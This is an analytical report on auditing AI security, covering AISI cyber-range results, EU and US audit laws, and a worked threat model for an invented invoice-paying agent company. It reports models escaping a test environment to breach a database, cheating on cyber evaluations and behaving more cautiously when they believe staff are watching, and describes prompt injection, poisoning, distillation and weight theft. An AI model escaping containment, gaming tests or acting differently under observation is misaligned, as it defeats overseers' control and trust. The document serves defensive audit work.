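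Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm done with AI compared with the harm done without it. It had no matched set of operations without AI, so its investigators relied on their knowledge of what such campaigns used to require. They judged that even a year earlier, the campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. That judgment is probably right about the activist, but an auditor can't use it to put a number in a threat model.

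Anthropic also notes that several of the most serious breaches came from operations where a person directed every step. Most of the methods were familiar, such as phishing and stolen credentials. All five operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Mythos class, so they may understate what an attacker could do with the strongest models.

### What the UK's tests found

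Controlled tests avoid the selection problem because the testers also count failures. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

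Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The table adds later results, including those on the industrial-systems range Cooling Tower and on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far.

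| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| July–August | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
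| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Zero Energy is a much better test than The Last Ones because its designers hardened the network and didn't plant a route through it. The models started without a network password and had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single fast run.

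AISI also measures how fast these abilities are growing. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a large set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

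AISI didn't replace the 4.7-month figure, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that a limit of 50 million tokens raised the best models' task length from about 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper.

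### What a year does to an audit

If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of 8 months gives about 2.8, and 4.7 months gives about 5.9.

Suppose an auditor assumes in January that an attacker's model can reliably do tasks that take an expert two hours. By the following January, that figure would be about 5.7 hours at the slower rate and 11.7 hours at the faster one. An intrusion that takes an expert eight hours would still be beyond the model at the slower rate, but within its ability at the faster one. The audit's finding could therefore be wrong by the end of the year even if the company had changed nothing.

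If the auditor finalizes the threat model three months before reporting, and the company relies on the report for a year, the model's assumptions will be 15 months old by the end of that year. In 15 months, task length grows about 3.7-fold at the slower rate and 9.1-fold at the faster one.

Attackers with money to spend may gain even more. If the 4.7-month trend became 60% steeper, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, and a year's growth would be about 17-fold. This is a rough illustration, because AISI calculated the two trends over different periods. But it shows that an auditor has to specify how much computing power the attacker can buy, as well as which model they use.

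### How long a capability stays in few hands

While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can control who uses it. Once an equally capable open-weight model appears, anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Access controls can therefore restrict the ability for at most the time between the closed and open-weight releases.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag for two leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it matched one released just under 7 months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on short tasks and further behind on the range. The open models were also cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a full-length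 run on a range with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an amateur could download the equivalent of today's best closed model well before the next yearly audit. By that audit, the best open models would match closed ones released 5 to 8 months after the current audit. An auditor who assumes the amateur has only today's open models will therefore underestimate the amateur for most of the year, and even an auditor who assumes access to today's best closed model will do so by the end of the year.

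Later evidence suggests that the lag depends on the skill. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. But in a test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never reached the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

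A one-in-ten success rate is poor for someone who wants to break into one particular company. It's much less of a problem for an opportunist, who could try 100 similar networks and expect to get into about ten.

The lag could grow if open-weight developers fall behind or stop publishing their best models. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps closed models have made since April. Attackers may get a capability before open-weight models have it, since the activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates used closed models through stolen keys.

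### Why test results may not become crimes

The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watching. Its builders had also turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test.

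In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do, since they could do better with a larger budget or a person guiding them.

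Evasion may be improving more slowly than other skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for Sol. This is only one comparison, and the Russian operation shows that agents can help malware get past known security products. Slower progress in evasion would still matter for weight theft, because a cap on outgoing data may force the thief to stay unnoticed for weeks.

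Some test scores may also overstate hacking ability. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model can pass a test by taking a shortcut.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before an attacker does. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. As long as the best models remain closed, defenders with access to them have a head start over attackers who rely on open-weight models. But defenders have to install each fix on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. A company that takes a month to install updates will lose much of its head start, and Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

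To profit from a break-in, attackers must also choose a victim, work out what the stolen data is worth, get paid and avoid arrest. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and handled the money. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

The test results are therefore strong evidence that a low-skilled attacker with a good model can take over a small, badly defended network, but much weaker evidence that the same attacker could steal the weights from a company with a competent security team. An auditor should err on the side of overestimating an attacker's ability to get in, and spend more of the audit measuring how quickly the company notices and responds.

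### Are a company's own agents possible attackers?

Developers' own agents also breached outside systems in 2026, for example when OpenAI's internal models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

It's debatable whether a model that breaks into a server to do well on a test is making a deliberate attack. An auditor could reasonably leave it to safety researchers, who have different skills, to work out why the model broke in.

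Access controls have to work whatever the reason for the intrusion. An agent with a researcher's credentials can reach the same files as the researcher, and if it copies the weights to an outside server, the developer loses control of them just as it would if a person had copied them. A malicious employee could also direct an agent to steal the weights, or an outsider could hijack one through prompt injection. In each case, the auditor has to find out what the agent's permissions would let it do.

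So an audit should treat a company's agents as possible attackers, at least when it tests access and containment. Agents resemble insiders, but the usual insider controls may not suit them. Many copies of an agent can work at once and through the night. The strongest agents are often unreleased models, and researchers sometimes run versions without safeguards to test them. A two-person approval rule for access to model weights gives little protection if both approvers can be agents running on the same model, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other.

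This may also expose a gap in existing standards. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover insiders who already have access to the systems that process the weights, and coding agents have the same kind of access if a company lets them work on those systems.

The auditor can start with a list of every internal agent, the credentials it holds, the networks it can reach and the person who can stop it. A tester can then use one agent's credentials to try to reach the weights, the training code and the open internet, while the auditor records which attempts succeed and how long the company takes to shut the agent down. Environments for testing hacking skills should come first, because the company has put a capable model there and told it to attack something.

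## What laws, standards and audit schemes require auditors to consider

No law yet requires auditors to run most of the tests described so far. The European Union's AI Act names several of the attacks but mostly lets companies check their own systems. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, but its law specifically addresses only one family of attacks, the theft or alteration of model weights. Technical catalogues cover many more attacks, but they are voluntary.

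### The attacks named in European law

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must withstand outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider's defences must also address, "where appropriate":

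- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which here means tampering with pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- flaws in the model.

The words "where appropriate" let the provider argue that an attack doesn't matter for its system. The argument is sometimes correct, but an auditor should ask for the reasoning in writing.

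It is also unclear what "confidentiality attacks" covers. A recital (part of the Act's explanatory introduction) gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model, according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute. The NIST taxonomy puts stealing secret weights in the same class as recovering medical records, so the phrase might cover weight theft and distillation too. But a company could reasonably read it as protecting only the people whose information is in the data. The general duty wouldn't settle this, because copying a model doesn't alter its use, outputs or performance.

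Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers do their own conformity assessments for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. An outside body assesses some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need outside approval.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems, *prEN 18282*. Its scope repeats Article 15's list almost word for word, so any extra precision will have to come from its detailed requirements.

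Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which are already in force. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them from 2 August 2026.

ASIS International reports that the Code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. The Code also covers insiders. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often have to at least match the state of the art. This standard rises as defences improve, without amendments to the Code, but experts can disagree about what the state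 of the art is.

The division between the Act and the Code can make compliance with Article 15 hard to audit. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model must address data poisoning under that article, but it usually can't see the training data. An auditor would have to rely on the model developer's statements or report that part of the duty as unchecked.

### Who must be audited in the United States

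Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Because audits are annual, the first reports could arrive as late as the end of 2028.

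The details below come from the Senate-engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so the signed law may differ. The audit duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

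That phrase could mean the weights of models that nobody outside the company can use yet, or any weights the company hasn't published. The broader reading makes more sense, because a thief gains just as much from the weights behind a public chatbot as from those of an unreleased model. An auditor should agree on the meaning with the company before the audit starts, since the narrow reading would exclude most of the models that customers use.

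The larger weakness is that the auditor mostly checks whether the developer follows a framework it wrote itself. If the developer promises only standard access controls, the auditor can confirm that they exist and report substantial compliance, even if a criminal gang could get past them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and a conscientious auditor could raise the problem there.

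The rules on independence and access are stronger. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably needed for the work, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models but isn't required to have experience in breaking into networks, which matters at least as much for protecting weights.

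A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or modification, counts only if it results in death or injury, so secretly copying a model would not by itself trigger a report under that heading. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers.

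California, by contrast, regulates the auditors. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists no attacks for auditors to consider and expressly requires no developer to undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The agency must also consider an auditor's own cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend it, which is sensible because criminals now target evaluators to reach restricted models.

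An earlier, more specific draft of SB 813 would have required certifying bodies to explain how they dealt with cybersecurity and model exfiltration, among other risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Certified developers would have entered a lawsuit with a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The legislature dropped both the list of risks and the presumption. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

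New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act imposes transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers but doesn't require an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized", so New York's treatment of model weights is probably close to Illinois's.

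On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies keep these promises, outside audits could begin well before Illinois requires them. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the reported commitments cover how the companies govern themselves without specifying which attacks they must withstand.

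### What the technical catalogues add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It requires the organisation to assess and treat the risks of its systems, but largely leaves the organisation to decide which attacks to consider. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it follows the standard. Two certified companies may have considered quite different attackers, so a buyer needs to see the risk assessment as well as the certificate.

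OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP has also published a list for agents. A list of ten is short enough for a small company to check every item, but too short to describe how an attacker would combine them.

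The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs, describes MITRE ATLAS as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access to a model or getting data out, and gives auditors and companies shared names for attacks. It has no pass mark, so a claim to have tested a system against ATLAS could describe very different levels of testing.

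Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for the auditing firm Eticas, report that at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk exist and argue that almost all of them stop at naming risks. Their own, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, has 70 subcategories mapped to 18 outside frameworks, including Article 15. Its main contribution is a procedure for turning a named risk into a grade.

One example is a model that reveals personal information from its context, the text it is currently working with. In published results, an early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when nothing in the prompt encouraged disclosure, 51% after one example of a model disclosing such information, and 84% after three. The method converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The worst severity sets the grade, in this case E, the lowest. Averaging the rates would have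 given 45% and hidden that the model's protection failed with only light prompting.

The highest severity starts at a disclosure rate of 60% for information in the current context and 30% for information memorised in training. The second threshold is lower because the user never supplied the memorised information and may not know the model has it.

Grading by the worst result makes the grade depend on how hard the auditor tried. An auditor who ran only the easiest of the three tests would have recorded a severity of 1 for the same model. Grades are comparable only when auditors use the same tests. Eticas keeps most of its thresholds private as part of its business, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the published ones as a first attempt. The example shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not that the grades predict real harm.

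### Which instrument covers which attack

In this table, "named" means the provisions described above, or the catalogue's entries, mention the attack. "General" means a broader duty or category could include it, and a dash means neither applies.

| Instrument | Poisoning | Copying through outputs | Recovering training data | Stealing or altering weights | Crafted inputs | Outside check required? |
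|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Named | Unclear | Named, as confidentiality attacks | Altering: general; stealing: unclear | Named | Only for some systems |
| EU Code, security duties | General | General | General | Named | General | Not by the duties described here |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | – | – | Named | General, for catastrophic risks | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | – | – | – | Probably named | Probably general | No yearly audit |
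| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | – | – | – | – | – | No |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Promised, not enforceable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | General | General | General | General | General | Only for a certificate |
| OWASP top ten, 2025 | Named | Under another entry | Named | Altering, as a supply-chain risk | Named | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Named | Named | Named, except property inference | Named | Named | No |
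| Eticas taxonomy | General | General | Named | General | General | No |

No law in the table clearly names distillation, so a company could meet every legal duty listed here without testing whether its monitoring can link 3,500 accounts that belong to one customer.

### How lists fall behind

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that mapped distillation campaigns to the ATLAS catalogue. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports matches under ten headings, from acquiring resources to exfiltration. But the campaigns also used techniques that ATLAS didn't cover, including a grey market of proxy services that hide where requests come from, pools of premium accounts that share the load, and central systems that send each request to whichever service has spare capacity.

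The missing techniques mostly concern how attackers buy and organise their access. Each resembles something an ordinary business might do, which may be why ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, omits them. An auditor working through ATLAS entry by entry would probably examine the company's own API carefully and never look at the resellers.

Lists can also fall behind when their editors remove a separate entry. OWASP's 2023 top ten had one for model theft. The 2025 edition moved model extraction into an entry called "unbounded consumption", which mainly concerns excessive use of computing power. The following year, companies reported extraction campaigns with tens of millions of exchanges.

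Laws are harder to update than catalogues, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the major regulations predate the widespread use of agents. Article 15's phrase about inputs that cause a mistake can be read broadly enough to cover a planted note that makes an agent send an email. It fits less well when the agent saves the note to its memory or passes it to another agent.

Eticas numbers each version of its taxonomy, ties every audit to the version in use at the time, and redirects old entries to their replacements. Its example of leaked personal information used version 2.0.0, and version 3.0.0 has since broadened and renamed that risk. Readers can tell which version an auditor used, but an old audit still doesn't cover new attacks.

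### How experts ranked the need for audit methods

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, set out to find which work would most improve AI security. They interviewed five experts to collect ideas, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society added more and scored each for importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each idea would take, and researchers counted the public projects already under way. The cost-effectiveness score was

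average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1)).

Developing methods to assess and audit AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance once the researchers had merged some overlapping ideas. Its cost-effectiveness score of 1.74 was second only to the 2.29 for a shared library of security resources. The paper's cost-effectiveness table leaves out the auditing idea, apparently because it already appears in the importance table.

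The importance ranking is sensitive to small changes in the scores. Before averaging, the researchers converted the scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Audit methods averaged 36.83, which, together with the reported spread, is consistent with twelve experts scoring the idea and four of them giving it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, the average would have fallen to about 29 and the idea would have dropped out of the top ten. The experts also disagreed somewhat more about this idea than about the typical one.

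Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI companies. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether commercial interests had influenced the recommendations. A panel of security experts might still tend to value security audits highly, so the result is better evidence that specialists see a gap than that the gap is the seventh most important.

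Gekker and colleagues also claim that many AI-specific risks, such as distillation and data poisoning, do not fit existing audit procedures. This is expert judgement, and they don't test any procedure, but it agrees with the evidence on both attacks. Auditors normally check a sample of records and confirm that only authorised people had access. The sample will usually miss a few hundred poisoned documents, and the access review may find nothing wrong with distillers' accounts, because those accounts are allowed to send requests.

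Auditors can still check parts of both problems with ordinary methods, such as who changed the fine-tuning data or whether staff closed suspicious accounts promptly. The claim is therefore a reason to develop new tests, but not to leave these attacks out of scope until those tests exist. Gekker and colleagues themselves recommend that auditors admit what they can't yet measure.

### Fixed lists or required outcomes

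A law or standard can give auditors a fixed list of attacks to check, or it can require an outcome, such as adequate protection for a model's weights, and leave auditors to work out what that involves.

Fixed lists make audits easier to compare and rules easier to enforce. If a rule requires a test for data poisoning and the company has no record of one, a regulator doesn't need to argue about what "adequate" means. A list also helps small companies, which may have no one who can write a threat model.

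Companies tend to prepare for whatever the auditor will check, and Gekker and colleagues warn that this may improve their scores without making them much more secure. Naming an attack in a rule also doesn't specify how strong the test must be. If a rule required only "testing for prompt injection", MELON's developers could have submitted its perfect result against fixed attacks, although Nasr and colleagues broke the defence with adaptive ones.

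A duty to achieve an outcome avoids some of this, because it still applies when an attacker invents a new attack. But somebody has to judge whether the company has met it. If that person works for the company, "appropriate" can come to mean whatever the company already does. Even an independent auditor may hesitate to fail a client on a judgement that the client's lawyers can dispute.

Other industries have tried to combine the two approaches. Gekker and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator moved from checking compliance with rules towards risk-based inspections after the Three Mile Island accident. The regulator also keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. Judging risk this way requires far more skilled people than AI auditing now has, so the approach would be difficult to copy soon.

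The best arrangement probably combines a legal duty to achieve an outcome, an independent auditor, and a dated minimum list of attacks. An agency should be able to update the list without new legislation, and the auditor should have to add any attack that is realistic under the company's threat model. California has part of this, since its agency must review its criteria regularly, but nobody has to be audited. Illinois's bill makes audits compulsory but has no such list. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so if the profession agreed on a minimum list before 2028, Illinois could start using it without changing the law.

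## Turning a list of attacks into tests, and deciding when the result expires

An auditor has to work out which tests to run from what the company owns and who might want it, because no law or catalogue gives a complete set. The results also need an expiry date, because the company's product and attackers' methods will change.

### From assets to a pass mark

Fernhill is an invented company that sells a hosted agent to small businesses. The agent reads emails from suppliers, checks their invoices against orders, and pays anything under $2,000 without asking anyone. Fernhill built the agent by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it on 300,000 of its customers' old invoices. It runs the model on rented servers.

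The auditor starts by listing the assets and where each one is. Fernhill's assets are its customers' money, their invoices and the fine-tuned weights. The auditor finds four copies of the weights: the one customers use, two old versions that nobody deleted, and a preview build for Fernhill's largest customer.

The auditor then chooses the attackers: a fraudster posing as a supplier, a rival who opens customer accounts, and an engineer about to leave on bad terms. Foreign intelligence services probably have little interest in small firms' invoices, so the auditor leaves these services out and records why. The auditor would need to reconsider that choice if Fernhill signed up a defence contractor.

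Three attackers and five families of attack make 15 combinations, but the attackers' limited access leaves only seven to examine. The fraudster can try prompt injection by email, and can poison the training data if Fernhill later trains on their invoices. The rival can use queries to try jailbreaking the model, copying it and recovering its training data. The engineer can reach the weights and the fine-tuning data.

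To rank the attacks, the auditor can multiply a rough yearly chance of success by a rough loss. Suppose successful injection has a 40% chance and would cost $500,000 (250 payments of $2,000), while theft of the weights has a 2% chance and would cost $3 million. The expected losses are $200,000 and $60,000. But the chances are guesses, and if the true chance of theft is 20%, its expected loss is $600,000 and it becomes the bigger risk. The ranking is good enough to decide where most of the audit time should go, but not to justify dropping any attack, especially one that could bankrupt the company.

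The best evidence comes from tests that a badly protected company would probably fail. An attempt to copy the model's weights is much stronger evidence than a written policy against copying them, because a careless company could have the same policy. Tests should also look like ordinary use. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's staff. The effects were small on average, but an account labelled "audit" could still produce slightly flattering results.

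The auditor should set the pass criterion before testing, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, if 2% of attacks work, it's easy to decide afterward that 2% is acceptable. Finally, the auditor should write down the validity conditions, which are the assumptions that must stay true for the finding to hold. The table's final column lists events that would break them.

| Attack family | Attacker | Access | Test | Evidence needed to pass | Event that reopens the finding |
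|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | Fraudster; rival for jailbreaks | Emails the agent reads; a customer account | Replace the model with a script that always obeys the attacker, then run adaptive attacks on the real agent in an isolated copy | The script can't pay an unapproved account; adaptive attacks stay below a limit set in advance | New model or tool, or a higher payment limit |
| Stealing or altering weights | Departing engineer | Working staff credentials | Try to copy the weights out, and to load an altered version | Both attempts fail and staff notice within an hour; a list of every copy | New copy, new hosting provider, or a change in who has access |
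| Data poisoning | Engineer, or fraudster whose invoices Fernhill reuses | Fine-tuning data | Submit harmless marked records by both routes | Reviewers catch the records; every batch has a signed history | New data source, or another round of fine-tuning |
| Recovering training data | Rival | Queries from a customer account | Plant invented invoices before fine-tuning, then run extraction and membership inference | The attack flags planted records no more often than held-back ones, within a stated margin | Another round of fine-tuning, or an API that returns more detail |
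| Copying through outputs | Rival with many accounts | Queries spread across accounts | Send repetitive requests from 50 test accounts | Staff link the accounts before 10,000 exchanges get through | New reseller, or a change to account limits |

One gap remains. Fernhill has no training records for the original model, so the auditor should report poisoning at that stage as unexamined.

### Four levels of assurance

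An auditor who inspects the servers deserves more trust than one who relies on the company's statements, even if both follow Fernhill's table. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference.

The assurance levels describe the audit, not the company's security, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's protections are terrible. RAND's security levels describe which attackers a company should be able to stop. A buyer needs to know both the assurance level and the security level.

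| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Main methods | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, with filters on or off; reasoning and token scores; a few internal documents | Private test suites, a short red-team exercise, interviews with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, longer red-team exercises, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
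| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites at short notice | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues also give very uncertain cost estimates: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They designed the levels for frontier developers, and a company like Fernhill probably couldn't afford even the first. Its auditor can still report which level the access most resembled.

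AAL-1 is best suited to attacks that need only queries. The auditor can try jailbreaks, prompt injection and extraction of known texts, and testing with the filters off shows how much of the protection comes from the model itself. But the auditor could find a backdoor only by guessing its trigger, and must rely mostly on what the company says about where the weights are.

At AAL-2, the auditor can check who approved the fine-tuning data, review how staff dealt with suspected distillers, and test a sample of the controls on the weights. This should expose sloppiness, but an auditor working from samples could miss a copy of the weights that nobody mentioned. An AAL-3 auditor can inventory every copy, scan the weights for backdoors, and review what every internal agent can reach.

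AAL-4 addresses the possibility that the company itself is lying, for example by hiding a copy of a model or falsifying the record of how it trained one. Even this level wouldn't solve data poisoning, because an auditor with full access to the training data still can't rule out a backdoor.

A single level can also hide a mismatch between different kinds of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues therefore rate access to the model, information about it and time separately in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. White-box access would be of little use in that time, because evaluators need to build tests, fix them and run them again.

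### When every part passes and the company still fails

Three of the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues describe would be easy to make at Fernhill.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible system and treating it as typical. Suppose Fernhill's preview build has a $50,000 payment limit because its largest customer asked for one. An audit of the standard product could be accurate and still miss this version, in which one successful injection costs 25 times as much. The auditor should choose systems from the full inventory, starting with those that could do the most damage rather than those with the most users.

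Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. The system's behaviour also depends on its filters, tools, memory, data sources and usage limits, and some companies send requests to different models at busy times. A week after the audit, a Fernhill engineer might relax a filter because it was blocking honest invoices. The auditor can record a hash of the whole configuration and have software compare it every day with a hash of the live configuration. If the auditor can only query the model, Brundage and colleagues suggest using a statistical signature of its outputs to check that the company deployed the model it submitted.

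A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts passes its own test. Suppose Fernhill responds to a bad result on an injection test by splitting its agent in two. The first agent reads emails and updates suppliers' details but can't pay anyone. The second pays approved suppliers but never reads an email. Each passes its own test, but a note planted in an email could get the first agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the second would then pay the fraudster while working exactly as designed. An auditor is more likely to find this by starting from the loss, money reaching the wrong account, and tracing every route to it.

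### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the auditor attacks Fernhill's agent 300 times and every attack fails. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. An agent with a 1% chance of failing each attack would still withstand all 300 about 5% of the time.

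A 1% success rate may not be low enough. If fraudsters send Fernhill's customers 1,000 malicious emails a month, it would mean ten hijacked payments. Supporting a claim of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million would take 3 million. One successful attack in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. Anthropic found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but even if those were a random sample, the result is compatible with failure in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

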